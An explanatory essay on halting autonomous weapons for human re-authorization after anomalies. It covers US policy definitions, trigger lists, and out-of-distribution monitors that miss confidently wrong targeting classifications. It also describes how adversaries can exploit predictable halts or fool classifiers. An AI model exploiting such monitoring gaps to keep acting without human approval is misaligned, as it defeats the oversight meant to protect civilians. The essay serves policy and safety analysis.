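# Requiring human re-authorization of autonomous weapons after anomalous events

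## What human re-authorization after an anomaly means

Human re-authorization after an anomaly is a proposed safeguard for autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person approving each one. A commander approves such a weapon for a particular period, area, type of target, and environment, and on the condition that its parts are working. These conditions are the weapon's operating envelope. Under the safeguard, a weapon that encounters conditions outside the envelope must stop attacking until a person makes a new decision to let it continue.

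Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. It can reportedly find, choose and attack targets with no radio link to an operator.

### The halt-and-ask sequence

Take a case that Just Security poses. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. May the drones now hunt for the tanks one by one? Just Security finds no clear answer in US policy. With a re-authorization rule in force, the drones would not start hunting, and events would go in this order:

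1. Trigger: a defined event or measurement obliges the weapon to stop. Here, the drones' sensors find lone vehicles where the attack plan had a formation.
2. Halt: the drones break off before any of them attacks.
3. Fallback: the drones do something safe in the meantime, such as circling at a distance or flying home.
4. Request: the drones transmit what has changed to an operator, ideally with images of the vehicles now in view.
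5. Human decision: the operator judges the situation as it now stands and answers yes or no.
6. Resumption or termination: after a yes, the drones continue, perhaps within tighter limits. After a no, they abandon the attack. If no answer comes, they do not attack either.

The rule about a missing answer is what separates this mechanism from most other ways of keeping a person involved.

| Arrangement | When a person acts | If nobody answers |
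| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before launch | Once, before the weapon leaves | The weapon carries on |
| Operator's veto | Whenever the operator notices a problem | The weapon carries on |
| Off switch | Whenever someone decides to shut the weapon down | The weapon carries on |
| Approval of every target | Before each attack | The weapon does not attack |
| Re-authorization after a trigger | After the weapon has halted | The weapon stays halted |

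Approval before launch covers the situation the commander expected, but gives no protection if that situation changes while the weapon is on its way. A veto allows for change, but only if somebody is watching, sees that something is wrong and acts in time. An off switch has the same weakness. It also depends on the machine and its connection, as Paul Scharre, an analyst at the think tank Center for a New American Security, pointed out in 2015 in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*. A software "kill switch" helps only while the link holds and the machine still responds to commands.

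Re-authorization relies on the weapon's own monitoring, instead of the operator, to detect anomalies. If the communication link breaks, the weapon receives no re-authorization and stays halted. But a fault that corrupts the targeting software might also disable the halt.

### Three categories of weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, categorizes weapons by who selects the target.

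A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives the example of the HARM, an American missile that homes in on enemy radars. It flies for about four and a half minutes and has little ability to search, so the crew has to launch it at a radar whose position they know or can guess.

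Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Israeli Harpy, for example, attacks radars and can circle over a wide area for more than two and a half hours until it finds one. Its users need to know only roughly where radars might be, and they may have no way to recall it.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed so that its operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The standard example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected ships since 1980. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a person normally controls the gun directly. When more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode that engages them faster than a human could.

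The same hardware can fall into different categories depending on how its users run it. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole attack by themselves, but in practice an operator reportedly makes the final call on each target. A re-authorization rule is also a choice about how to run a weapon, which operates autonomously between triggers but waits for human approval after one, as a semi-autonomous weapon would.

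US policy does not require a person to approve every engagement, though many officials and commentators believe it does. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons for its 2023 edition, wrote partly to correct them. The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop." It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and Horowitz argues that people can supply that judgment before launch. His example is a future air-to-air missile that searches for its own target in jammed airspace. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile, but nobody can overrule it after that.

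A general duty to halt and ask would therefore go further than current US policy, although the directive does require a weapon that cannot stay within its users' intended limits to end the engagement or obtain more operator input. The directive may also change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5, 2026 to issue an update. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense a week later, concerned that a rapid revision could limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

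### Human circuit breakers

The idea of halting a failing weapon until a person has looked at it goes back at least to Scharre's 2015 article, and Scharre took it from the stock market. On May 6, 2010, a large automated sale interacted with high-frequency trading programs, and the Dow Jones index fell nearly 10 percent within minutes. Researchers and prosecutors have since disputed how much the sale and a trader's manipulation each contributed to the fall. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices plunge. Scharre proposed "human circuit breakers" that would halt an autonomous system's actions when it begins to fail. The proposal is only half a sentence long and leaves open what would trip the breaker and how anyone would reset it.

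Scharre's 2016 report explains the reasoning in more detail, but with a slightly different mechanism. Its circuit breaker is a person who approves each engagement, so that one mistake cannot become a series. The model is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Its radars and software track the incoming rounds and mark no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft, and a person then confirms each target. Market circuit breakers, by contrast, halt trading only after a price movement triggers them. Re-authorization after an anomaly is more like the market version than like C-RAM. This matters when using the report as evidence, because the fielded systems that Scharre praises have a person in every engagement, which is a stronger safeguard than a person who comes in only after a trigger.

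Scharre notes that a handful of stock-market circuit breakers trip on an average trading day, and that more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. Exchanges can tolerate this because each halt binds every trader in the affected stock, but in war the enemy keeps moving while the weapon is halted.

The 2016 report's account of risk is its more durable part. Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the damage it could do between when it begins to fail and when a person can correct it. This depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long the failure lasts. Scharre compares weapons that could all use the same flawed radar-seeking sensor. A HARM would have only a few minutes and a narrow field of view in which to find a wrong target. A Harpy would have hours and a wide area, but only one warhead.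 A reusable autonomous drone could attack one wrong target after another until it ran out of missiles.

Scharre writes no equation, but for a simple count of wrong attacks the argument comes to this:

wrong attacks ≤ n × min(r × t, m)

Here n is the number of weapons with the same fault, r is the rate at which each one attacks, t is the time from failure to correction, and m is the number of attacks each has ammunition for. A drone with six missiles that attacks every five minutes can make six wrong attacks if correction takes half an hour, but only one if it takes five minutes.

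People can spend most of the time before a failure is corrected working out what has happened. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre recounts, the operators took eight minutes to discover that a cooling valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another had stuck open. Under a veto, a failing weapon keeps attacking while its operator works out what is wrong, whereas an automatic halt stops the attacks first. This is the best argument for the mechanism, because it holds even if operators are slow and confused.

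### The case for a halt

Testing cannot find every situation in which a weapon will fail. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. The date line was well known, but no test had revealed its effect on the software. Scharre argues that testers can harden a system only against known risks, and that an enemy will look for the unknown ones.

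Even a thoroughly tested weapon can fail often if it is used enough. A fault that appears once in 10,000 encounters with friendly forces would appear about 100 times in a million. Identical software makes this worse because a whole fleet of drones could make the same mistake, whereas thousands of soldiers are unlikely to, since each may judge the same situation differently. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) list the risk of a single failure leading to many wrong engagements among the reasons people give for demanding human control.

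Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp make a related case in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*. They expect states to field weapons that work without human input, and they want commanders to be able to rejoin the decision when a weapon meets circumstances its data did not cover. Their example is the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when a warning system showed five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real first strike would involve more. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

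The example supports human judgment better than it supports automatic triggers. The Soviet computer rated its data as highly reliable, so a halt triggered by a low reliability rating would not have occurred. If nobody foresaw a failure, nobody may have written a trigger for it either. Halting on any departure from familiar conditions, instead of on a list of known faults, would only partly solve this problem.

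### The case against

Halting for re-authorization takes time that some weapons don't have. Phalanx has an automatic mode because a person cannot keep up with a large missile attack. If the gun stopped during such an attack to wait for re-authorization, a missile could get through.

Jamming could also prevent a halted weapon from ever receiving re-authorization. Militaries want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can cut the link to remotely controlled ones, and Horowitz points to a possible war in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Scharre replies that communications are rarely all or nothing. He suggests that a person in a nearby vehicle could approve targets over a short-range, jam-resistant link, and notes that an image of the target needs little bandwidth. This is plausible for aircraft flying together, but less useful for underwater vehicles, which have difficulty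 communicating even without an enemy.

An enemy who learns what triggers the halt can trigger it on purpose. A halt is designed to be predictable, which makes it open to what Scharre calls "behavioral hacking," the exploitation of a system's predictable behavior.

A halt does not guarantee a good decision afterwards, because the person who restarts the weapon may not understand what the restart permits. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defense battery shot down a British Tornado, and US forces then kept their Patriots on standby. Nine days later, a Patriot battery's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The operator brought the battery to "ready," not knowing or forgetting that it was set to fire automatically. It fired and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate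 checking, can also lead to a bad decision.

These drawbacks are greatest for a ship's gun that has seconds to fire, and much smaller for an aircraft that can circle for an hour and return to its target. Scharre likewise finds that supervised defensive weapons have clear value, and that the value of fully autonomous offensive weapons is less clear. A rule requiring every autonomous weapon to halt and ask would be hard to defend, but the case is considerably stronger for loitering offensive weapons, which usually have a communications link.

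### An invented example

This case and its numbers are invented. A commander authorizes ten armed loitering aircraft to attack armored vehicles for one hour inside a 10 km by 10 km area. One operator watches all ten. Together, the aircraft make 1,000 target observations in that hour, counting one each time an aircraft's software examines and classifies an object. Of these, 990 are ordinary and 10 are anomalous, meaning they fall outside the conditions for which the commander approved the aircraft. For example, an aircraft might observe a type of vehicle absent from its software's training data, or an armored vehicle with an ambulance parked against it.

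Under the US definitions, these are autonomous weapons, because the operator has not selected particular vehicles. "Armored vehicles" is a class of target, and under the directive's glossary even a particular model of tank does not count as a "specific target group." If the operator can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable, the weapons are operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

An operator who had to check every observation would have 3.6 seconds for each. An operator with only a veto would have to spot the 10 anomalies among the 1,000 observations while the aircraft kept attacking. With re-authorization and a faultless detector, the operator would receive 10 requests, on average one every six minutes.

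The average makes the arrangement look more workable than it is, because anomalies can come in bunches. If a column of unfamiliar vehicles drives through the box, several aircraft running the same software may halt within the same minute and send their requests to the same person. If the enemy is jamming the link then, the requests will not arrive, and those aircraft will circle without attacking until the link returns or the hour runs out.

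## Deciding which events must halt an engagement

In the invented case, ten of the 1,000 observations fall outside the conditions the commander approved. For a weapon to halt for such observations, someone must first write those conditions down as a list of triggers. A usable trigger states what the weapon measures, the value at which it must halt, and whether one aircraft halts or all of them do. "Halt if the satellite position and the position computed from onboard motion sensors differ by more than 100 meters for five seconds" comes much closer to that standard than "Halt if navigation is unreliable," because an engineer can program it and a tester can check it.

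Triggers fall into five classes, and different people have to write them.

### Limits of the authorization

The commander can set these limits before launch, mostly as fixed numbers, such as one hour, an area of 10 km by 10 km, or a maximum number of strikes. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recommends limits of this kind. It describes fail-safes, calibrated by users before launch, that would make a weapon stop, destroy itself or return to a set area if it malfunctioned or strayed outside its boundaries in time or space.

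Even numerical limits need careful wording. An aircraft just inside the permitted area can fire at a vehicle outside it, so the area limit has to apply to the target's position as well as the aircraft's. The time limit should apply to the moment of impact. A cap on strikes is harder because the aircraft can keep a common count only while they can communicate. If the commander allows the ten aircraft 20 strikes in all, each needs a fixed allotment of two in case it loses contact.

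A restriction on target type is less firm than a hard limit because a weapon can apply it only through a target profile, a set of measurable features such as heat, weight, speed or shape. If a weapon is restricted to armored vehicles, its software must decide in flight whether an object is one.

An engagement can go wrong without breaching any of these limits. For example, an aircraft could attack an armored vehicle with an ambulance beside it, 30 minutes into the permitted hour and in the middle of the permitted area.

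### System health

Engineers have to write most of the health triggers because they know which faults make a weapon unreliable. The glossary entry for "failure" in the Department of Defense directive could serve as a checklist. It includes malfunctions, software errors, jamming, false signals and decoys. It also includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield," for which engineers cannot program a trigger.

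The glossary's term "operating state" is more useful for this purpose. It means a variable, or set of variables, that reflects the system's status. Engineers can list the states in which the weapon may attack and treat every other state as a trigger. The weapon then halts even on a combination of faults that nobody thought to list.

Lost navigation and disagreement between sensors are good grounds for a mandatory halt. When the communications link is lost, an engineer can measure how long it has been silent, but only a commander can decide whether that is a reason to stop. Stopping would let an enemy with a jammer halt the whole group, while continuing would leave the aircraft beyond the reach of the operator's veto. Boulanin and colleagues advise users to plan for jamming with narrower target types and fail-safes that work without the link.

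Triggers based on system health miss errors that the sensors share. For example, two cameras pointed at the same inflatable decoy will give matching readings. These triggers also miss cases where a weapon in perfect working order attacks the wrong vehicle, which can happen without any fault to detect.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Software that learned to recognize tanks from images may fail on a tank unlike any in those images, such as one under an improvised metal roof. Only the developers know what the training data contained, so they have to write the trigger for unfamiliar inputs. It usually scores how unusual an input is and halts the engagement when the score exceeds a threshold. Although the software applies the threshold as a hard rule, whoever sets it must judge how many needless halts to accept in return for fewer missed anomalies.

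This trigger misses inputs that the software misclassifies with high confidence. Amoroso and Tamburrini's report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, cites tests in which researchers deliberately tried to fool machine-learning systems, and the systems made mistakes that a human operator would easily have caught. Whether a target looks familiar also has little to do with whether attacking it is lawful. For example, a tank whose crew is about to surrender may look just like the tanks in the training images.

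### Departures from the plan

Mission planners can record the expected route, search pattern and pace of attacks, and have any large departure from them halt the engagement. Pace is the most promising trigger. If 20 strikes are allowed in an hour, an average of one every three minutes, planners might halt all ten aircraft after three strikes in five minutes. This limits how many wrong attacks can happen before a person looks, whether the cause is the sensors, the software or an enemy deception. Stock-market circuit breakers work in the same way.

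Other departures are harder to define. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior." A monitor can apply that standard only if someone has recorded what the users intended. Militaries also want autonomous weapons to adapt, but a strict limit on route would halt an aircraft that was sensibly flying around an air defense battery. Planners can therefore write hard rules for pace and position, but need judgment for tactics. None of these triggers would detect a weapon that follows the plan exactly while attacking the wrong vehicles.

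### Changes in the scene or the orders

The law of war, as Boulanin and colleagues summarize it, already requires the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the attack may cause disproportionate civilian harm. Some lawyers say an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because everything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on. On their view, the duty to suspend the attack applies throughout the hour in the invented case.

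Commanders and military lawyers can list the relevant events beforehand: civilians near the target, soldiers surrendering, enemy troops leaving a building. Recognizing these events mostly takes judgment. A house may stop being a lawful target when the troops leave, yet look the same from the air. Programmers could make a weapon hold its fire when it detects a white flag, but people also surrender in other ways. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that target profiles alone cannot handle such changes, and that human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. A trigger list for a less predictable setting should therefore include halts called by people, including observers on the ground who can see what the aircraft's sensors cannot detect.

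New rules of engagement are a simpler trigger because they arrive as a message. The trigger fails if the message does not get through. One remedy is an authorization that lapses unless the operator keeps renewing it, though a jammer could then halt the weapon by blocking the renewals.

### Measurable limits and open clauses

A drafter could require a halt only at a short list of measurable limits, such as time, area, number of strikes and loss of navigation. Testers can check whether the weapon halts at each limit, and investigators can check the logs for a breach after an accident. But the list will omit any event the drafter did not foresee.

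The alternative is an open clause that requires a halt in "unexpected conditions." Such a clause could cover any event, but it constrains no one, because programmers have nothing specific to implement and, after an accident, the manufacturer and the commander can both argue that they had expected the conditions. Policy on autonomous weapons already has clauses like this. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without making clear what level is appropriate or who decides. Some governments worry instead that open wording will bind them too much. In a United Nations transcript of expert talks on autonomous weapons, Israel's delegate warns that the word "circumstances" might need a qualifier to prevent an overly broad reading.

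Boulanin and colleagues think it may be difficult, and perhaps counterproductive, to write criteria for human control in technical detail. That is good advice for international rules, which have to outlast any particular technology, but much weaker advice for one weapon's specification, which engineers can revise when the weapon changes. The policy can use open wording, provided that somebody has to turn it into numbers for each weapon and mission.

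The directive partly follows this pattern. It requires a weapon to complete engagements within a measurable time and area, and within "other relevant environmental and operational constraints," which can't be measured until someone lists them.

Listing the conditions under which the weapon may attack, and halting it whenever any of them is not met, helps with events the drafter did not foresee. The list still covers only what somebody chose to measure, and a long list will often halt the weapon because of chance failures. Suppose it has 20 conditions, and each fails by chance in one observation out of 100. If the failures are independent, about 18 percent of observations will breach at least one condition. The operator in the invented case would then receive roughly 180 requests in the hour instead of ten.

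An open clause also works better as an instruction to people. An operator can follow an order to halt the aircraft on seeing anything the approval did not anticipate. As with a veto, though, this works only while the operator is watching.

### The scattered formation

Just Security's case of the tanks that scatter before the drones arrive is hard because nothing has obviously gone wrong. The key term in US policy is "specific target group," which the directive defines as "a discrete group of potential targets," such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks." A general class or type of target, like the armored vehicles in the invented case, does not qualify. At launch, the formation fits the definition almost word for word, and the drones count as semi-autonomous weapons because an operator has selected the group they will attack. Just Security complains that the Pentagon has not made clear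 how tightly bound such a group must be.

One reading is that the group consists of those particular tanks, wherever they go. Israel's delegate made a general argument at the UN talks that supports this reading: once the people responsible for an attack have determined the specific targets, a human has already made the critical judgment. But those tanks would be hard to identify. A tank moving at 30 km/h could travel 10 km in the 20 minutes between the sighting and the launch, so by launch the formation could be anywhere within an area of more than 300 square kilometers. A drone that finds a lone tank there usually couldn't tell whether it belonged to the formation. In practice the drones would attack any tank of the right kind in the area, and the definition doesn't allow a kind of tank to be a target group.

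The reading would work if a surveillance aircraft had tracked each tank continuously since the first sighting. Without such tracking, the scattering is an anomaly and the drones should halt. Just Security similarly suggests that searching for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment, even if the drones stayed inside their assigned area. If the drones then attacked unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

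Amoroso and Tamburrini draw a similar line. They attribute the choice of targets to the human who launches a salvo of homing missiles to destroy "that specific line of enemy tanks." They doubt that this holds when the British Brimstone missile searches for targets inside a "kill box" designated by an operator, although they call this a borderline case. Britain's experience supports their doubt. An earlier Brimstone had only an autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to modify the missiles so that a person could select the target with a laser. Once the tanks scatter, the brigade's attack on a line of tanks becomes a kill-box search.

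Many sensible trigger lists would miss this case. The drones are on time and inside their area, the objects they see are tanks, their systems work, and a lone tank looks like the ones in the training images. A departure-from-plan trigger would halt them if the plan specified an attack on a formation and the drones began a search instead. Writing the group into the authorization would be more dependable. For example, it could require at least eight tanks within 500 meters of one another, no more than 2 km from the reported position and no more than 40 minutes after the sighting. The drones would halt if they did not find such a group.

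The operator's answer also affects how the weapons are classified. An operator who picks out individual tanks from the drones' images has selected the targets, so the weapons remain semi-autonomous. If the operator only replied "continue", the drones would select the targets, which would make them autonomous weapons under the US definition. Using them that way may need approval from senior Pentagon officials.

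The directive's definition may not last. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the June 2026 presidential memorandum ordering an update of the directive also requires a yearly review. A drafter would therefore do better to spell out the group's limits than to cite the definition.

### Matching control to the mission and the place

A trigger list that suits one mission may be useless for another. Boulanin and colleagues combine limits on the weapon with control of the environment, through exclusion zones, barriers and warnings that keep civilians away, and with human supervision, which allows users to intervene. At a workshop in Stockholm in 2019, experts worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air. The exercise suggested that no single combination of controls fits every attack. The less users can predict, observe or control the surroundings, the more they need tight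 limits on the weapon and close supervision. The type of target also matters. A warship is military by nature and will probably still be a lawful target when the weapon reaches it, whereas a bridge is a lawful target only while destroying it offers a military advantage.

The study also suggests that supervision can be lighter while a weapon is traveling than when it is armed and searching. The triggers for a halt could differ between these phases too. A navigation error on the way to the target area might only need correcting, but the same error over the target area should halt the attack.

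This framework helps a drafter think of controls but does not settle how much control is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to settle that with "if-then" rules that states would agree on by treaty. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part sets the minimum human control the law would require.

| If | Then |
| --- | --- |
| No exception applies | A person selects each target, or chooses among targets that software suggests |
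| The attack is on a known military objective that people chose at the planning stage | A person approves the attack after confirming that no change in the battlespace affects its lawfulness |
| The targets are people or crewed vehicles in a place without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert | A person approves each attack |
| The weapon only defends occupied sites or vehicles against incoming shells and rockets | A person supervises and can veto |
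| The weapon loiters, swarms or makes learned decisions | This counts strongly in favor of having a person select each target |

They would allow a weapon to choose targets with no further human involvement only if the limits on time and space were strict enough that a human reliably made the choice.

Under these rules, the ten aircraft in the hypothetical case could not fly their mission as planned, because they loiter, rely on learned classification, and attack crewed vehicles where ambulances may appear. A person would have to select every target, and a halt after an anomaly would not be enough. The disagreement is over whether a commander who approves a class of target for an hour within a set area has made a human decision about each vehicle the aircraft then attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini think not. US policy leaves room for the view that the commander has, and re-authorization after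 an anomaly makes sense only for those who accept that view.

Their rules are still useful for writing triggers. Each exception depends on a condition, and a weapon should halt when that condition no longer holds. For example, if a treaty allowed lighter control in a desert because it was empty, that reason would no longer apply once a civilian truck appeared.

### Sample triggers for the invented case

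The case and the thresholds in the table below are invented, and a real program would have to set its thresholds by testing. An unfamiliar type of vehicle should trip the novelty trigger, and an ambulance parked against an armored vehicle should trip the trigger for protected people and vehicles. A trigger for "any person within 100 meters" would be easier to test than one for "anyone who appears unarmed," but infantry often accompany armored vehicles, so the aircraft might halt at almost every target.

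The commander here has chosen a minute without contact as a trigger for halting the engagement. This limits how long aircraft can attack under outdated orders, but also prevents the group from fighting through sustained jamming.

| Trigger | Who sets it | What halts | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A strike would land after the hour ends | Commander | All ten aircraft | Wrong attacks within the hour |
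| The aircraft or its target is within 200 m of the edge of the box | Commander | That aircraft | Wrong attacks well inside the box |
| An aircraft has made two strikes | Commander | That aircraft | Errors in the first two strikes |
| The software's label for the target changes during the approach | Developers | That aircraft | A label that is steady but wrong |
| Satellite and motion-sensor positions differ by more than 100 m for five seconds | Engineers | That aircraft | An error that affects both equally |
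| The operator has had no contact with an aircraft for 60 seconds | Commander | That aircraft | Orders sent during those 60 seconds |
| The novelty score is above its threshold | Developers | That aircraft | Unlawful targets that look familiar |
| The group has made three strikes in five minutes | Mission planners | All ten aircraft | A slow series of errors |
| An ambulance, or anyone who appears unarmed, is within 100 m of the target | Commander and lawyers | That aircraft | People under cover or inside buildings |
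| New rules of engagement arrive | Higher command | All ten aircraft | Messages that do not get through |
| The operator or an observer sees something the approval did not anticipate | Commander, as a standing order | Whichever aircraft the operator chooses | Anything nobody is watching |

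## Detecting those events while the weapon is operating

A weapon can halt for an event on its trigger list only if its onboard systems can detect it. A clock is enough for the time limit. Mistaken identity is much harder to detect, because the weapon has no correct label in flight to check its identification against. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, notes that correct labels are often unavailable once a system is in use, so engineers watch for changes in the data instead. Such a monitor detects unusual images, so it can raise an alarm when the software has labeled an image correctly and miss errors on ordinary images.

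### Limit checks and sensor comparisons

The simplest detector compares a measurement with a fixed limit, such as the aircraft's position with the edge of the permitted area. If the measurement is accurate, this check catches every breach and raises no false alarms. Engineers can also verify and certify such rules, which is rarely possible for a neural network. But an aircraft whose satellite receiver is wrong by 3 km can pass the check while flying well outside the area.

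A second sensor covers part of that gap. The aircraft measures the same quantity in two ways and halts if the results differ by more than ordinary noise explains. Suppose the satellite and motion-sensor positions have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 20 m in a given direction. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of √(20² + 20²), or about 28 m. The 100 m limit in the sample triggers is 3.5 times that. If the errors follow a bell curve, working sensors would differ by that much in about one reading in 2,500, and requiring the difference to last five seconds makes a chance halt even rarer.

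Motion sensors drift, so a fixed limit that suits the first minutes of a flight may be too tight later. A Kalman filter deals with this by predicting each reading from earlier ones and estimating how far off the prediction is likely to be. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a version for vehicle positioning that adjusts its estimate of the sensor's noise as conditions change. A designer can promise a particular false-alarm rate for such a check if the noise model is right. Like any comparison of sensors, the check misses errors that the sensors share.

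Position errors are easier to detect because an aircraft can measure its position in several ways and compare the results. For a complex vision task, there may be no good alternative to the neural network, and therefore nothing to compare its output with.

### Scoring unfamiliar images

The trigger for unfamiliar inputs relies on methods called out-of-distribution detection. The October 2025 survey by Hodge and colleagues distinguishes two kinds of unfamiliarity. In a covariate shift, familiar objects look different, as tanks do at night if the training images all show daylight. In a semantic shift, the objects are new. A good classifier may still recognize the tank at night, but it can't correctly classify a vehicle that isn't on its list of labels.

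One common way to score how unfamiliar an image is uses the classifier's own confidence. The classifier gives each label a number z, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

p(label i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose an image gets logits of 5 for "tank," 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bus." The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5, so the probability of "tank" is 148.4 / 158.5, or 94 percent. An aircraft set to halt below 90 percent would carry on.

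Now suppose a second image gets logits of 1, −2 and −3. Each is 4 lower than before, which suggests that the image matches every label less well. The probability of "tank" is still 94 percent, because lowering all the logits equally divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. The energy score keeps the information that softmax loses:

E = −ln Σ exp(zⱼ)

The energy is −5.1 for the first image and −1.1 for the second. Higher energy means a less familiar image, so a threshold of −3 would halt the aircraft for the second image only.

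Distance scores use features, a long list of numbers that the network computes from the image at an earlier stage. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these features lie from the center of the nearest class, allowing for how widely that class spreads in each direction. A nearest-neighbor score measures the distance to the closest images in a reference set. Developers can compute the same distance for each reference image and set the threshold at the value that 99 percent of those distances fall below.

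About 1 percent of familiar images should then trigger the detector, if those in the field resemble the reference set. The mathematics does not guarantee that unfamiliar images will get unusual scores.

### Confident errors

The hardest case is an unfamiliar object that the software labels wrongly with high confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier learns only the features that separate the classes it knows. So one trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently misclassify an airplane that has some of those features.

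A targeting system could fail in the same way. Suppose its software has learned to tell tanks from trucks by looking for tracks instead of wheels, and its camera picks up a tracked excavator. The softmax probability of "tank" is high and the energy is low. The distance score is also normal, because the excavator has tracks like a tank. All these scores are computed from the same features, so if the features don't distinguish the two vehicles, no threshold will. Unlike an error made with low confidence, this one doesn't show up in the scores, and the system outputs a confident "tank," the label that permits an attack.

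Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showing it dogs. The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly is scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary input. A coin toss would score 0.5, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537. Li and colleagues also tested 14 larger image classifiers. With thresholds set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, confidence-based scores also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones.

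A network can be confidently wrong about an object that looks nothing like its training images. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proved that a very common type of network gives arbitrarily high confidence far from its training data. Far enough out, the network's logits change linearly, so the gap between them can keep growing. With two labels, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent confidence and a gap of 5 gives 99.3 percent.

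The known remedies help only partly. Developers can train a network on examples of "anything else," but Li and colleagues found that this works only when the examples resemble the unfamiliar objects that appear later. Training a network to be unsure about outliers lowered its accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered images of familiar objects. Detection improved only slowly as models grew larger. Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived. For a weapon, I think that conclusion goes further than the evidence requires, since a detector that catches some anomalies is still useful. But nobody should treat a normal score as evidence that a target is genuine, so triggers that do not depend on the classifier, such as a cap on strikes, matter more.

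### Tests on radar and aerial images

Unfamiliar surroundings can cause failures that are difficult to detect, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives the example of a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

The most relevant test comes from US Navy and Air Force laboratories. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) used simulated radar images with heavy random noise to train 50 networks to recognize ten types of military vehicle. They then applied a nearest-neighbor detector set to flag about 1 percent of images like the training ones. The table gives the range across the four networks they examined most closely.

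| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly labeled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

With three of the four networks, a halt based on this detector would have stopped the weapon for most of the noise-free simulations, although the software handled them well. Based on the published counts, the detector would also have let through 44 to 77 percent of the real images from similar angles that the networks mislabeled. Among all the real images from similar angles, the networks mislabeled the flagged ones more often than the others, but Rainey and colleagues conclude that the score is a poor proxy for whether the classifier can do its job.

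Detection was similarly weak on ordinary aerial photographs. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (November 2026), Almansour and Tonguz trained networks on one collection of aerial scenes and tested them on others. One network's accuracy fell from 98 to 84 percent on a new collection. Six scores, each computed from a single image, detected the change with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77. With one kind of error held at 5 percent, the other was between 83 and 88 percent.

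Each score took less than 4 milliseconds on a graphics processor, so speed was not the obstacle. Tests that compared a batch of 16 to 64 images with the training data generally did better, but a batch takes time to collect, and an aircraft can't use the result to identify which vehicle is unusual.

### Combining monitors

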